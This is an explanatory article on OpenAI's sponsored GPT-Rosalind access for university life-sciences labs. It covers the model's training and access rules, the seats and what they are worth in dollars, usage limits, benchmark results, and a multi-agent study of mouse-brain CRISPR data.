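# The Rosalind Academic Plan: OpenAI's sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind for university labs

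## What was announced, and the model behind it

The Rosalind Academic Plan gives university labs sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of AI models for life-sciences research, which is open only to users the company has approved. OpenAI introduced the plan on 15 October 2026 in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. Labs at universities in the United States can apply, according to OpenAI's help page for the models, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The lab's principal investigator (PI), the scientist who heads it, or a designated lead must submit the application. Sina Finance (2026) reported on 16 October that the plan provides up to 30 free seats, each for one person, for 12 months, but no access to the API, which lets a lab's own software call a model directly.

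### A general model with further training

OpenAI named GPT-Rosalind after Rosalind Franklin, the British chemist whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* described it as the company's first series of models for a single field. GPT-Rosalind is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers.

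The clearest account of how OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind is the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers the June 2026 version. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI explains there that it took GPT-5.5, its flagship general model at the time, and continued training it on data "related to beneficial life sciences capability". The card does not list the data, so outsiders cannot tell which organisms, methods or databases they cover. OpenAI says it did not specifically train the model on virology or on the creation of biological threats.

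OpenAI says the extra training left GPT-Rosalind about as capable as its base model, GPT-5.5, outside biology, but it published no separate results for other fields. A lab that mainly wants help with grant budgets or ordinary Python scripts therefore has little reason to choose GPT-Rosalind over GPT-5.5. Even within biology, its lead over GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own tests was mostly a few percentage points.

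The training also changed which questions the model refuses, and this may matter more to some groups than the scores do. General models decline certain advanced biology questions because the same knowledge can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, and relies primarily on reviewing who gets to use it, a practice it calls trusted access. This is why a ChatGPT subscription alone does not unlock the model. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. Labs whose legitimate questions are repeatedly refused by general models have the most to gain from this approach.

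GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also often uses fewer tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads and writes) than GPT-5.5 for the same work. Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) attributed the saving to more efficient "internal routing" for scientific problems, but this is a guess, since OpenAI's account of the June version gives token counts without explaining them.

OpenAI recommends the model to bioinformaticians, computational biologists and biologists in early discovery, when researchers are still looking for a gene, protein or mechanism worth pursuing. They might ask it to compare conflicting papers, interpret a gene-expression dataset, find out why a lab protocol failed or plan the next experiment. The commercial argument for focusing on this stage is that a new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to go from target discovery to US approval, and a better choice at the start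 improves every later step. That improvement was still a forecast when the model came out. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) noted in April that only a few AI-discovered or AI-designed drugs had reached clinical trials, and that no fully AI-discovered drug had passed phase 3, the large trials that usually precede approval.

### The tools around it

Much of the work that OpenAI advertises for GPT-Rosalind happens outside the model. A sequencing experiment can produce far more data than a model can usefully read at once, and OpenAI's help page recommends against having it do so. Instead, researchers tell the model where the files are and ask a specific question. The model then helps choose an analysis, runs the steps on the data and interprets the results, while the raw files stay in storage. This usually happens in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing and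 running code.

The Life Sciences Research plugin is an add-on for Codex that connects a model to more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools. It consists of "skills", which are packaged procedures for common jobs such as looking up a protein structure or searching for a sequence. Anyone can install the plugin and run it with OpenAI's general models, but according to the help page, installing it does not give access to GPT-Rosalind. In June OpenAI added a second plugin, Life Sciences NGS Analysis, for next-generation sequencing, which reads millions of DNA fragments in parallel. This plugin passes each request to a smaller agent built for that type of analysis and records the steps so that an expert can review them.

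OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* demonstrates how the parts work together, using the example of a scientist studying tumor DNA from a liquid biopsy, a test that looks for traces of cancer in blood or another body fluid. The sequencing plugin turns the processed records into an interactive notebook that highlights recurring alterations and weak signals. The scientist focuses on KRAS G12C, a mutation that changes one building block of a protein involved in many cancers. The Life Sciences Research plugin then collects sourced evidence on drugs against the mutant protein and on how tumors become resistant to them. Viewers inside Codex display the altered position, its counterparts in related proteins and the pocket where the drug binds. The session ends with options for follow-up work. OpenAI chose the example, and KRAS G12C is a thoroughly studied target with approved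 drugs, so the demonstration illustrates the intended workflow but is not evidence that the system finds anything new.

Rosalind Workbench puts such viewers and guided analyses into one research workspace within Codex and ChatGPT. At launch, its guided analyses covered quality checks on raw sequencing files and two forms of RNA sequencing: bulk, which measures gene activity across a whole sample, and single-cell, which measures it cell by cell. Torres (2026), in *No. 024*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in scientific practice, described Workbench as built on GPT-Rosalind, but according to OpenAI's help page, people can use Workbench without access to that model. The two are easy to confuse because OpenAI's product page, *Rosalind*, uses that name as a brand for both the model and the workspace. Someone who reports using "Rosalind" may therefore well be working with a general model.

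The Academic Plan runs on ChatGPT Business. A Business workspace is a shared ChatGPT account for a team, with central billing and controls over members, which a group can set up online without negotiating a contract. Its Standard seats include Codex, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview*. OpenAI bills API use separately. ChatGPT Enterprise is the larger product that institutions buy under contract, and its security and privacy arrangements do not automatically extend to labs on the Academic Plan. An ordinary Business subscription does not enroll a lab in the plan or give it access to the model.

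### From a preview for companies to a plan for labs

OpenAI launched the first version on 16 April 2026 with *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). It did not say then which general model it had built on, though it compared GPT-Rosalind with GPT-5.4. The launch was a research preview, an early release to a limited group, and only qualified ChatGPT Enterprise customers in the United States could take part. The first organizations named were the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organization. Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life sciences product work, told reporters that the limits were meant to get as much use as possible out of the model while reducing the potential for misuse, Axios reported. More than 100 scientists had raised a similar concern earlier that year, when they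 called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI systems.

The April rules did not explicitly exclude universities, and the Allen Institute's inclusion shows that applicants did not have to be drug companies, but the conditions suited large institutions. Applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, maintain governance and compliance controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure, well-managed environment. Pharmaceutical companies have departments for this, which a university lab of a dozen people usually lacks. A lab whose university had no Enterprise agreement could not qualify at all. OpenAI has not published a count of academic users from this period, so it is unclear how many got access through their institutions.

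On 29 May, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it was extending access to vetted developers and to U.S. government partners working on biodefense, public health and pandemic preparedness. Academics could apply, but OpenAI asked for defensive uses, such as surveillance or medical countermeasures, so the program was of no use to a lab studying, say, plant development.

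GPT-Rosalind-5.5 followed on 3 June. With its release, OpenAI opened the preview to eligible organizations outside the United States, as Tech Times reported, and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk became a customer. OpenAI also began offering a workspace it manages to qualified organizations without an Enterprise account, a less conspicuous change that mattered more to academics. An Enterprise contract was no longer strictly required, but OpenAI still reviewed an organization's governance and security, and a single lab remained an awkward applicant.

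On 29 July, OpenAI announced free access to its general models for 100,000 researchers in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). This is a separate program that does not include GPT-Rosalind. By 10 August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 seats, for a first group of 10,000. It started a waitlist and used a lottery to choose among eligible applicants. OpenAI also faced competition for academic users. Torres dates Anthropic's offer of free seats for scientists at nonprofit research institutions to 27 August, and OpenAI's release of Workbench to the day after.

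On 11 September, OpenAI ended the research preview of GPT-Rosalind and made the model available worldwide to eligible organizations, still through trusted access. Workbench stayed in preview. OpenAI also announced that published prices would apply from 5 October, so grant-funded labs would need to budget for the model as well as pass a review.

The Academic Plan came ten days after those prices took effect. It was news because the lab was the applicant, with the PI in charge of access, and because the seats were free. The plan is available in fewer places than the commercial offer. A company in Copenhagen can apply for GPT-Rosalind, but a university lab there cannot use the Academic Plan. Labs whose universities already have an Enterprise agreement are supposed to go through that agreement.

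Industry remained central to the business. On 20 October OpenAI announced that it had acquired Orchestra Bio, whose software helps drug companies coordinate development programs, and that it would combine the team and technology with Rosalind. On 30 October it published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) for the next generation of the model. OpenAI offers this model as GPT-6 Rosalind Research to a limited set of organizations with the appropriate tier of approval, and version 5.5 continues alongside it. The name "GPT-Rosalind" on an approval notice or in a published result can therefore refer to different generations of the model, so a lab comparing the notice with the result needs to check the version number.

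## What an approved lab receives and what it is worth

An approved lab receives up to 30 Standard seats in a ChatGPT Business workspace, free for 12 months, though a small group may get fewer. GPT-Rosalind is available there through ChatGPT and Codex, and the PI or lab lead controls which workspace members can use it. Under OpenAI's ordinary Business rules, a seat belongs to the workspace, not the user, so a lab can pass one from a departing rotation student to a new postdoc.

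Each seat also includes OpenAI's general models and ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks such as preparing reports and spreadsheets. The plan includes the research tools too, but anyone can use those with a general model, so what the plan adds is the specialized model and a free seat to run it on.

Help is more limited. Labs can contact OpenAI Support about setup, model access, billing and technical faults, but OpenAI's main help page for the models lists no training for them. OpenAI's separate program for individual researchers includes training in using ChatGPT for research, according to the company's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. A PI may therefore need to set aside time to teach the group, particularly members who have never used Codex.

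### What the plan leaves out

The plan's main exclusion is API access. A researcher can ask GPT-Rosalind in Codex to annotate 200 gene variants, but the lab's own software cannot send each new variant directly to the model. This rules out building GPT-Rosalind into a lab database or testing it automatically on thousands of questions. A lab cannot get API access just by paying for it, because OpenAI reviews access to the GPT-Rosalind API separately. Sina Finance reported that the exclusion applies to the plan's first phase, so OpenAI may add the API later, but designing a project that depends on this would be risky.

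The plan also doesn't include API credits. OpenAI advertises up to $500 a month in credits for ordinary paid Business workspaces, subject to conditions. Those credits don't give access to GPT-Rosalind, but a lab could spend them on using general models in its own software.

Approval for GPT-Rosalind does not enable Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep a customer's prompts and answers. Customers who buy Business online cannot get Zero Data Retention or a business associate agreement, the contract that US health-privacy law generally requires before a supplier handles identifiable patient records for a hospital or clinic. A lab that works with such records should settle these terms before applying.

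### Which model, and how much of it

OpenAI approves organizations for GPT-Rosalind in two tiers. The Research tier, for frontier biological work, includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research and GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research. The Discovery tier, for everyday scientific work, includes only a version of the 5.5 model, with stricter monitoring. OpenAI does not say on its help page which tier academic labs receive.

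OpenAI's other publications do not settle which version a lab receives. OpenAI announced the plan two weeks before it published the system card for the GPT-6 version, so the original offer was probably for version 5.5. But OpenAI's rate card, which lists what each model costs in ChatGPT, limits the 5.5 models to "select Enterprise plans" and opens the GPT-6 version to approved Business organizations with Research access. The Academic Plan is based on Business, so under a literal reading of the rate card, a lab could use the GPT-6 version or none at all. OpenAI probably did not write the rate card with the academic offer in mind.

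In September OpenAI also promised that all eligible organizations would keep getting the latest Rosalind models. The tier rules have since narrowed that promise, and a lab with Discovery approval now needs a further review to use GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Each lab can use only what its approval notice and activation instructions specify, so the PI should confirm the model and tier before planning a project.

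The free Standard seats have a five-hour limit and a weekly limit on work in Codex and ChatGPT Work, which share one allowance. A student who uses Codex to rewrite plotting scripts in the morning may have less left for GPT-Rosalind in the afternoon. OpenAI does not state on its help page or rate card how much GPT-Rosalind work a Standard seat allows. The more expensive GPT-6 version may well use up the allowance faster.

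Under the ordinary Business rules, a lab will not run up a bill by accident. OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* explains that when members reach their limit on a feature, ChatGPT blocks it unless the workspace has bought credits, the units in which OpenAI charges for extra use. Buying credits is optional, and only workspace owners can do it. They can also switch on automatic recharge, which buys more credits when the balance runs low. A lab without a budget for extra use is better off leaving this off. OpenAI does not say on these pages whether sponsored seats follow different rules, so the offer's own terms take priority.

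### The value in dollars

An ordinary Standard seat costs $20 a month with annual billing, or $25 with monthly billing. For a lab that fills every place, the sponsored year is worth:

30 seats × 12 months × $20 = $7,200

At the monthly rate, a full lab would save $9,000. A lab of twelve would save $2,880 at the annual rate, because unused seats are worth nothing. The plan does not provide Premium seats, which have higher limits and no five-hour limit, and cost $100 a month with annual billing, five times the Standard price. The saving for a full lab is therefore not the $36,000 that Premium seats would cost.

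The $7,200 is the price of ordinary seats without GPT-Rosalind, so it does not include the price of using the model. There was no charge for using it during the research preview. IT Brief New Zealand reported that use would not consume customers' credits or tokens.

OpenAI now charges for model use by the token, with separate rates for input (what the model reads), output (what it writes) and cached input (text it has recently processed and reads again). Cached input is discounted, which matters for agents such as Codex because they reread the same instructions, code and earlier results at every step.

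OpenAI's API price list, *Flagship models*, gives the price of the 5.5 versions of GPT-Rosalind as $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached tokens and $25 per million output tokens. In ChatGPT, the same models cost 125, 12.5 and 625 credits, which implies that 25 credits are worth about $1. The same ratio holds for several of OpenAI's general models.

Suppose two researchers spend three months comparing gene activity in diseased and healthy tissue. They start with raw RNA-sequencing files and want to end with a ranked list of genes worth testing, with published evidence for each. They give Codex 100 tasks. In an average task the model reads 200,000 new tokens, rereads 800,000 cached ones and writes 20,000. Over the whole project that makes 20 million input tokens, 80 million cached tokens and 2 million output tokens. With GPT-5.5 Rosalind the cost is:

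(20 × 125) + (80 × 12.5) + (2 × 625) = 4,750 credits, or about $190

The table compares this with other models, assuming each uses the same number of tokens. Dollar figures convert credits at 25 to $1.

| Model | Credits for the project | Approximate cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 Rosalind, either tier | 4,750 | $190 |
| GPT-6 Rosalind Research | 9,500 | $380 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model | 6,800 | $272 |
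| GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper general model | 1,700 | $68 |

These token counts are assumptions, but they are reasonable. They come to 17 credits a task with GPT-6.2 Sol, slightly above the 2 to 15 that OpenAI gives as typical for that model in Codex. Without caching, all input would be charged at the full rate, and the project would cost $550 with GPT-5.5 Rosalind instead of $190. Storage and the computing needed to process the raw sequencing files would cost extra with any model.

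The figure for GPT-6 Rosalind Research depends on a promotional price that OpenAI guarantees only through 31 December 2026. Through the API, OpenAI charges $15 per million input tokens, $1.50 per million cached tokens and $75 per million output tokens. At those rates, the same project would cost $570. If OpenAI raises the ChatGPT price to match the API's, the cost in credits will rise by half.

The unpublished usage allowance determines whether a sponsored lab saves these sums as well as the price of the seats. Thirty people working in pairs at this pace would complete 60 such projects a year, which would cost $11,400 at the 5.5 rates and $22,800 at the current GPT-6 rates. Either amount exceeds the price of the seats. But if members kept reaching their limits, the lab would have to wait or buy credits, and it would save less.

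The plan is therefore probably worth a few thousand dollars a year to a typical group, and more if several members do computational work every day. That would help a lab, but it is much less than a researcher's salary. For a lab whose requests general models often refuse, the approval may be worth more than the discount. Other labs could skip the application and do the example project with GPT-6.2 Sol for $68, if the cheaper model does the work well enough.

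### When the 12 months end

No lab can complete a sponsored year before October 2027. OpenAI does not explain on its main help page whether labs can renew after that year, or whether their seats expire or become paid. A PI should find out before entering payment details.

At current prices, keeping all 30 seats would cost $7,200 a year, or $750 a month without an annual commitment. Most labs could keep fewer, and six seats for the people who do the data analysis would cost $1,440 a year. Model use beyond the included limits would cost extra. A lab that runs four projects like the example each year could budget another $760 for GPT-5.5 Rosalind, which cautiously assumes that the seats' allowance covers none of that use.

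Paying for the seats may not preserve access to the model. Organizations with Business agreements can apply for GPT-Rosalind commercially, but OpenAI does not say on the help page whether an academic approval carries over, so the lab might have to pass another review in the middle of a project. University purchasing rules can add further delay. OpenAI does not accept purchase orders, bank transfers or payment by invoice for Business plans bought online, so a university that requires one of these would need to negotiate a contract with OpenAI's sales team.

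Buying credits is a poor way to prepare for the end of the year, because they expire 12 months after purchase, are normally nonrefundable, and do not keep the model available. A lab that expects to leave should instead download its files, conversations and saved procedures while the workspace is still active. The owner of a lapsed ordinary Business workspace may be able to reactivate it by buying a new subscription, but a lab should not rely on this to preserve its data.

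Dependence on one supplier is harder to put a price on. Over a year, lab members will write instructions that suit GPT-Rosalind, save workflows in Workbench and learn how Codex behaves. Some of this will still be useful if the lab switches to another model, because OpenAI publishes the Life Sciences Research plugin on GitHub and the lab could keep using the same database connections with a general model. GPT-Rosalind's analytical choices are harder to replace. Another model may use a different statistical test or rank the same genes in a different order, so the group would have to check its procedures again.

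The same problem affects published results, because OpenAI can withdraw a model while a paper is still under review. On 13 February 2026 it removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several other models from ChatGPT but left them available through the API, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card (Business, Enterprise/Edu)*. It later withdrew GPT-5.4 from Codex for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account, while API users kept access. Labs on the Academic Plan could therefore lose a version of GPT-Rosalind that API customers can still run. OpenAI currently lets customers with Research access keep using version 5.5 for existing work, but gives no end date on the help page.

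Much of this risk disappears if the lab keeps the code. When Codex analyzes an RNA-sequencing dataset, it can write a script in a common language such as Python or R that filters the data, runs the statistics and draws the figures. Anyone with the script, the data and the same software versions can rerun the analysis on a university computer without GPT-Rosalind. A lab that loses access to the model would find this kind of analysis less convenient, but it could still reproduce its results. Readers can also inspect the code line by line, which they cannot do with the model.

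Saved code does not cover decisions the model made in prose. If GPT-Rosalind read 60 papers and ranked one gene above another, no script will reproduce that ranking, and even the same model may answer differently next time. The lab can keep the prompt, the full answer, the date, the exact model name and the list of papers so readers can see how the lab reached its choice. It can also have a scientist score the candidates against written criteria, which another group could then apply without any model. Keeping these records takes little effort during the project, but they may be impossible to reconstruct after the workspace closes.

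## How well GPT-Rosalind does research tasks

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 solves more biology research tasks than GPT-5.5, the general model OpenAI built it from. On OpenAI's broadest test, it solved 36.1% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 25.7%. But a lab choosing a model in December 2026 can also use general models from the GPT-6 generation, which are much stronger than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's June scores do not show that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 beats these newer models.

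The relevant test results depend on which version a lab can use. Labs with Discovery approval can use only version 5.5, which OpenAI tested in June. OpenAI reports results for GPT-6 Rosalind Research in the system card addendum of 30 October, which covers medicinal chemistry, genomics and quantitative biology, and applied life-sciences research, separately from tests of dangerous capabilities. The addendum is the best starting point for a lab with Research approval, because the June scores are for a model with an older base. The April scores, for the first version, are now mainly of historical interest.

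### A test of 750 research tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Many biology benchmarks consist of short questions with one correct answer, which are easy to mark but unlike most of a scientist's work. For LifeSciBench, 173 scientists with PhD-level training and industry experience wrote 750 tasks that resemble requests to a well-informed colleague, according to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026). The model writes a free-form answer to each task. In 53% of the tasks it must also interpret material such as a figure, a table or a DNA sequence, and 79% take several steps.

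The tasks cover seven kinds of work: evidence handling, analysis, design and optimization, scientific reasoning, validation and operations, translation (connecting laboratory findings to their likely effects in patients), and scientific communication. OpenAI listed six when it released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 two weeks earlier, because it combined translation and communication.

Another 453 experts, who had not written any of the tasks, reviewed them and agreed 98.3% of the time that a task reflected realistic work. But all the task authors had worked in biotech or drug companies, and OpenAI acknowledges that the benchmark leaves out many specialties. The overall score is therefore a better guide for a lab working on drug targets than for one studying root branching.

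Each task has its own marking criteria, 25 on average, such as a correct calculation, a necessary caveat or a sound reason for a decision. A model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the credit, or 18 of 25 criteria if all count equally. An answer can reach the right conclusion and still fail because it overlooks a limitation of the assay, the lab test that produced the data. GPT-Rosalind passed about 271 tasks and GPT-5.5 about 193. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but GPT-Rosalind still failed nearly two-thirds of the tasks.

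GPT-5.5 also graded the answers, using the experts' criteria. Buntz (2026) reported this in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*, based on an interview with Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life-sciences research. GPT-Rosalind also outscored Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 on LifeSciBench, but OpenAI's lead over other developers is less certain because a model used as a grader may favor answers that resemble its own. This bias would not obviously help GPT-Rosalind against GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not include Anthropic's Claude models in the comparison. Jiao said OpenAI would put portions of LifeSciBench and two other benchmarks on independent leaderboards, where other developers could use them.

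The size of GPT-Rosalind's lead depends heavily on the kind of task:

| LifeSciBench tasks | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 passed | GPT-5.5 passed | Lead in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All tasks | 36.1% | 25.7% | 10.4 |
| Translation | 57.7% | 36.8% | 20.9 |
| Scientific communication (only 9 tasks) | 71.1% | 56.3% | 14.8 |
| Text only | 45.1% | 29.9% | 15.2 |
| With attached material or web links | 28.1% | 21.9% | 6.2 |

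The last two rows matter most to a computational lab. GPT-Rosalind leads by about 15 points when the prompt contains everything the model needs, but by only about 6 when the model has to extract something from a figure or a long sequence file. OpenAI recommends GPT-Rosalind to bioinformaticians, but their questions usually come with files, so many of them will probably see a smaller improvement than the one in the overall score.

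GPT-Rosalind also did better than GPT-5.5 on criteria that call for judgment. It earned 44.7% on criteria requiring output an expert could act on, compared with 29.1% for GPT-5.5, and 44.8% on handling uncertainty and caveats, compared with 29.3%. This might help a PI decide whether an animal result justifies a larger study. For instance, the model could point out that the dose was unrealistic for humans or that the animals lacked an important feature of the disease.

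GPT-Rosalind did much worse on tasks that required exact answers, passing only 14.8% of those with a numeric answer and 24.0% of those that required a sequence or structure. It passed 27.3% of tasks on designing constructs (engineered pieces of DNA), little better than GPT-5.5. OpenAI notes that strict marking may partly explain these results, because a small formatting difference can make an exact answer fail. But labs often need exact answers. If a student asks for the repair template in a CRISPR gene edit (the piece of DNA that the cell copies into its genome), one wrong base may introduce a mutation.

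On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the credit but passed less than 20% of the time. OpenAI found that models often found relevant evidence but missed an important constraint or didn't finish a calculation. An experienced scientist may spot the gap quickly, but a new student could easily trust such an answer because much of it is right.

### Chemistry, genomics and work at the bench

On its three narrower tests in June, OpenAI found smaller leads over GPT-5.5, along with some savings in tokens:

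| Test | What it covers | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Tokens used by GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MedChemBench | Designing and choosing drug molecules | 27.5% | 25.1% | 7.2% fewer |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of biological data | 21.6% | 20.4% | 31% fewer |
| LabWorkBench | Understanding changes to lab protocols | 63.2% | 55.8% | 5.3% fewer |

GeneBench is probably the closest of these to what a computational lab would do in Codex. The model is given realistic data and must plan a valid analysis, check the data's quality, build a statistical model, correct for problems and reach an answer that could guide a decision. The tasks come from several fields, including spatial transcriptomics, which maps gene activity across a tissue, and proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. GPT-Rosalind failed nearly four-fifths of the time. Its lead of 1.2 points is about one extra correct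 answer in 100, and OpenAI did not give the number of tasks in its June announcement, so the difference could easily be chance.

Fewer tokens can still be worth having. OpenAI's product page advertises a 53.7% "increase in performance per token" on GeneBench, which a hurried reader could mistake for a 53.7% increase in accuracy. OpenAI does not name the comparison model there, but the June results against GPT-5.5 give almost the same number:

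(21.6 ÷ 20.4) ÷ (1 − 0.31) ≈ 1.53

GPT-Rosalind needs about 35% fewer tokens for each correct answer. The free seats have usage limits, so a lab could complete more analyses before it has to wait, if the limits depend on tokens in a similar way.

The same method reproduces the advertised gains of 18.0% on MedChemBench and 19.6% on LabWorkBench. For LifeSciBench, OpenAI advertises a gain of only 4.42%, even though GPT-Rosalind's pass rate was 40% higher than GPT-5.5's. If OpenAI used pass rates there too, GPT-Rosalind must have used about 35% more tokens than GPT-5.5. Part of its lead on LifeSciBench, its largest, might then come from using more tokens, and GPT-5.5 might have narrowed the gap with the same allowance. OpenAI could instead have used average marks, which would make this calculation invalid.

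MedChemBench tests medicinal chemistry tasks. Models interpret drawings of molecules, predict how potent or toxic a compound will be, choose between candidates and work out the steps needed to make a given molecule. The improvement was 2.4 points, which a chemist would be unlikely to notice in everyday use, and both models failed most of the tasks.

LabWorkBench provides better evidence of an advantage. OpenAI based it on changes scientists had made to real protocols, and the model has to connect a change with its effect on the experiment. A lab might ask a similar question when a reaction stops working after someone switches to a new buffer. The data are proprietary, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers during training. GPT-Rosalind's lead of 7.4 points suggests its extra training helped it reason about lab methods, although no one carried out the model's advice as part of the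 test.

### What the first version could do

In April OpenAI compared the first GPT-Rosalind mainly with GPT-5.4. On BixBench, a public test of bioinformatics and data analysis, GPT-Rosalind scored 0.751, slightly above GPT-5.4's 0.732, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI described GPT-Rosalind's score as the best among models with published scores.

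GPT-Rosalind had mixed results on LABBench2, a public benchmark of research tasks such as finding papers, using databases, manipulating sequences and designing protocols. It did better than GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks. The clearest improvement was on CloningQA, where a model designs the DNA and enzyme reagents for molecular cloning, the insertion of a piece of DNA into a carrier that cells can copy. In the June results, however, version 5.5 barely improved on GPT-5.5 at designing constructs. The tests and models differ, but the April CloningQA score is not a reliable guide for a lab that mainly wants help with cloning.

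OpenAI also worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to design gene therapies, to test GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences. One task was to predict a sequence's function and the other was to generate new sequences. Compared with 57 earlier scores from human experts, the best of GPT-Rosalind's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile on prediction and around the 84th on generation.

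Scoring the best of ten attempts is generous. If a single attempt had a one in five chance of matching a leading expert, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts would do so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Dyno could identify the best submission because it had measured results to compare against. A lab with a new question has no such results, so it may choose the wrong answer from the ten. The test suggests that GPT-Rosalind can produce expert-level answers in this area, but a user cannot count on getting one on the first attempt.

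### Nearly 2,000 agents and a mouse brain

A research project by OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the research institute Scripps Research gives a better idea of how GPT-Rosalind works outside benchmarks. The three organisations described it in October 2026 in a preprint on bioRxiv, a server where biologists share papers before journal publication, and in OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*, published on 21 October.

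Before GPT-Rosalind was used, scientists disrupted 1,947 disease-linked genes with CRISPR and then measured gene activity in the nuclei of about 7.7 million mouse-brain cells, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). PerturbAI released the dataset in March, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-Rosalind had no part in choosing the genes or running the experiments.

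Such data show which genes become more or less active after each disruption, but not why. To find a plausible explanation, a biologist has to look at the affected cells, read about the disrupted gene and search for a connection with the genes that responded. This can take days for one interesting gene, and few groups could do it for nearly 2,000.

The team divided the work among many agents, each a separate run of the model with its own assignment. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026), the preprint gives the number of agents as 1,946. That is almost one for each disrupted gene. The agents analyzed cell responses, searched the literature and related the results to known biology. The system then combined their findings into a searchable atlas of genes, cell responses, earlier studies and possible mechanisms.

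All this took 32 minutes. The researchers estimated that a person reviewing comparable results gene by gene would need several months to a year, but they did not time anyone doing it. Much of the speed came from running so many agents at once. If each had worked for the full 32 minutes, they would have worked about 1,040 hours in total, or 43 days for a single agent running nonstop.

Dividing the work also let the system consult more of the literature. In the largest comparison, the many agents produced more than 700 references, while a single agent produced 11. This probably helps when the relevant finding is in an obscure paper. But the count does not show how many of the references were relevant, or whether the agents interpreted them correctly.

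For a sample of the reports, biologists compared the many agents' output with a single agent's, without knowing which was which. They considered novelty, support from evidence, priority for follow-up and their confidence in the explanation. They preferred the many agents' version in 75% of comparisons.

This figure measures which report experts found better, and both reports in a pair could be wrong. Experts might have preferred the many agents 75% of the time whether the many agents found the true mechanism for 20% of genes and the single agent for 10%, or the rates were 80% and 60%. A longer report with more references can also look more convincing without being more accurate. To measure accuracy, the team would have to test a sample of the proposed mechanisms in the lab and count how many were correct.

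One lead concerned DCTN1, a gene linked to Perry syndrome, a rare inherited brain disease. When scientists disrupted the gene, genes involved in making cholesterol became more active. GPT-Rosalind suggested that a change in cholesterol transport might be responsible. A lab could test this by comparing where cholesterol accumulates in cells with and without the disruption. If the distribution were the same, the explanation would be much less likely. The preprint presents the idea as a hypothesis, and the team has not established DCTN1 as a drug target.

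The study is good evidence that many agents can quickly turn a large dataset into leads that experts consider worth reading. It gives a PI little reason to choose GPT-Rosalind over a general model, because the blind comparison tested many agents against one and could have had the same result with GPT-6.2 Astra. Without API access, a lab on the Academic Plan would struggle to work at this scale. It could more realistically take the 20 strongest results from its own screen and investigate them in Codex.

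In its announcement of the plan, OpenAI also describes how academic labs use GPT-Rosalind. These examples can help a PI think of a first project, but a company naturally chooses successful ones, so they aren't evidence of how often a typical lab would benefit. In April OpenAI mentioned a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory on protein and catalyst design but gave no results. The work with PerturbAI continues, and the partners now plan to use data from living animals to look for drug targets.

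### Compared with the general models of late 2026

OpenAI's general models have improved greatly since June. On 20 November the company published a new version of its medicinal chemistry test in OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*. It contains 99 tasks drawn from 117 papers and patents. Most of them put the model at a point in a past research project, with the target, the chemists' aim and some of the results up to then. IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), a Chinese news report, gave the share of available points that four general models earned at a setting that allows very long reasoning:

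| Model | MedChemBench, November 2026 |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 84.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% |

OpenAI described different contents for the June and November versions of the benchmark, and the scoring may differ too, so GPT-Rosalind's 27.5% from June can't be used to conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra is three times as good. Comparing models within the November table is more useful. GPT-6.1 Sol, from OpenAI's cheaper line, scored 24 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, specialized training had put GPT-Rosalind 2.4 points ahead of GPT-5.5. A full generation of general progress seems to have mattered far more in this field than specialized training, and the newest general models have probably overtaken GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

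One task required the model to join a central structure to two side groups while keeping a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra did this correctly in all ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and produced a ring with only 15 atoms, and the related GPT-5.6 Luna split the molecule into two unconnected pieces.

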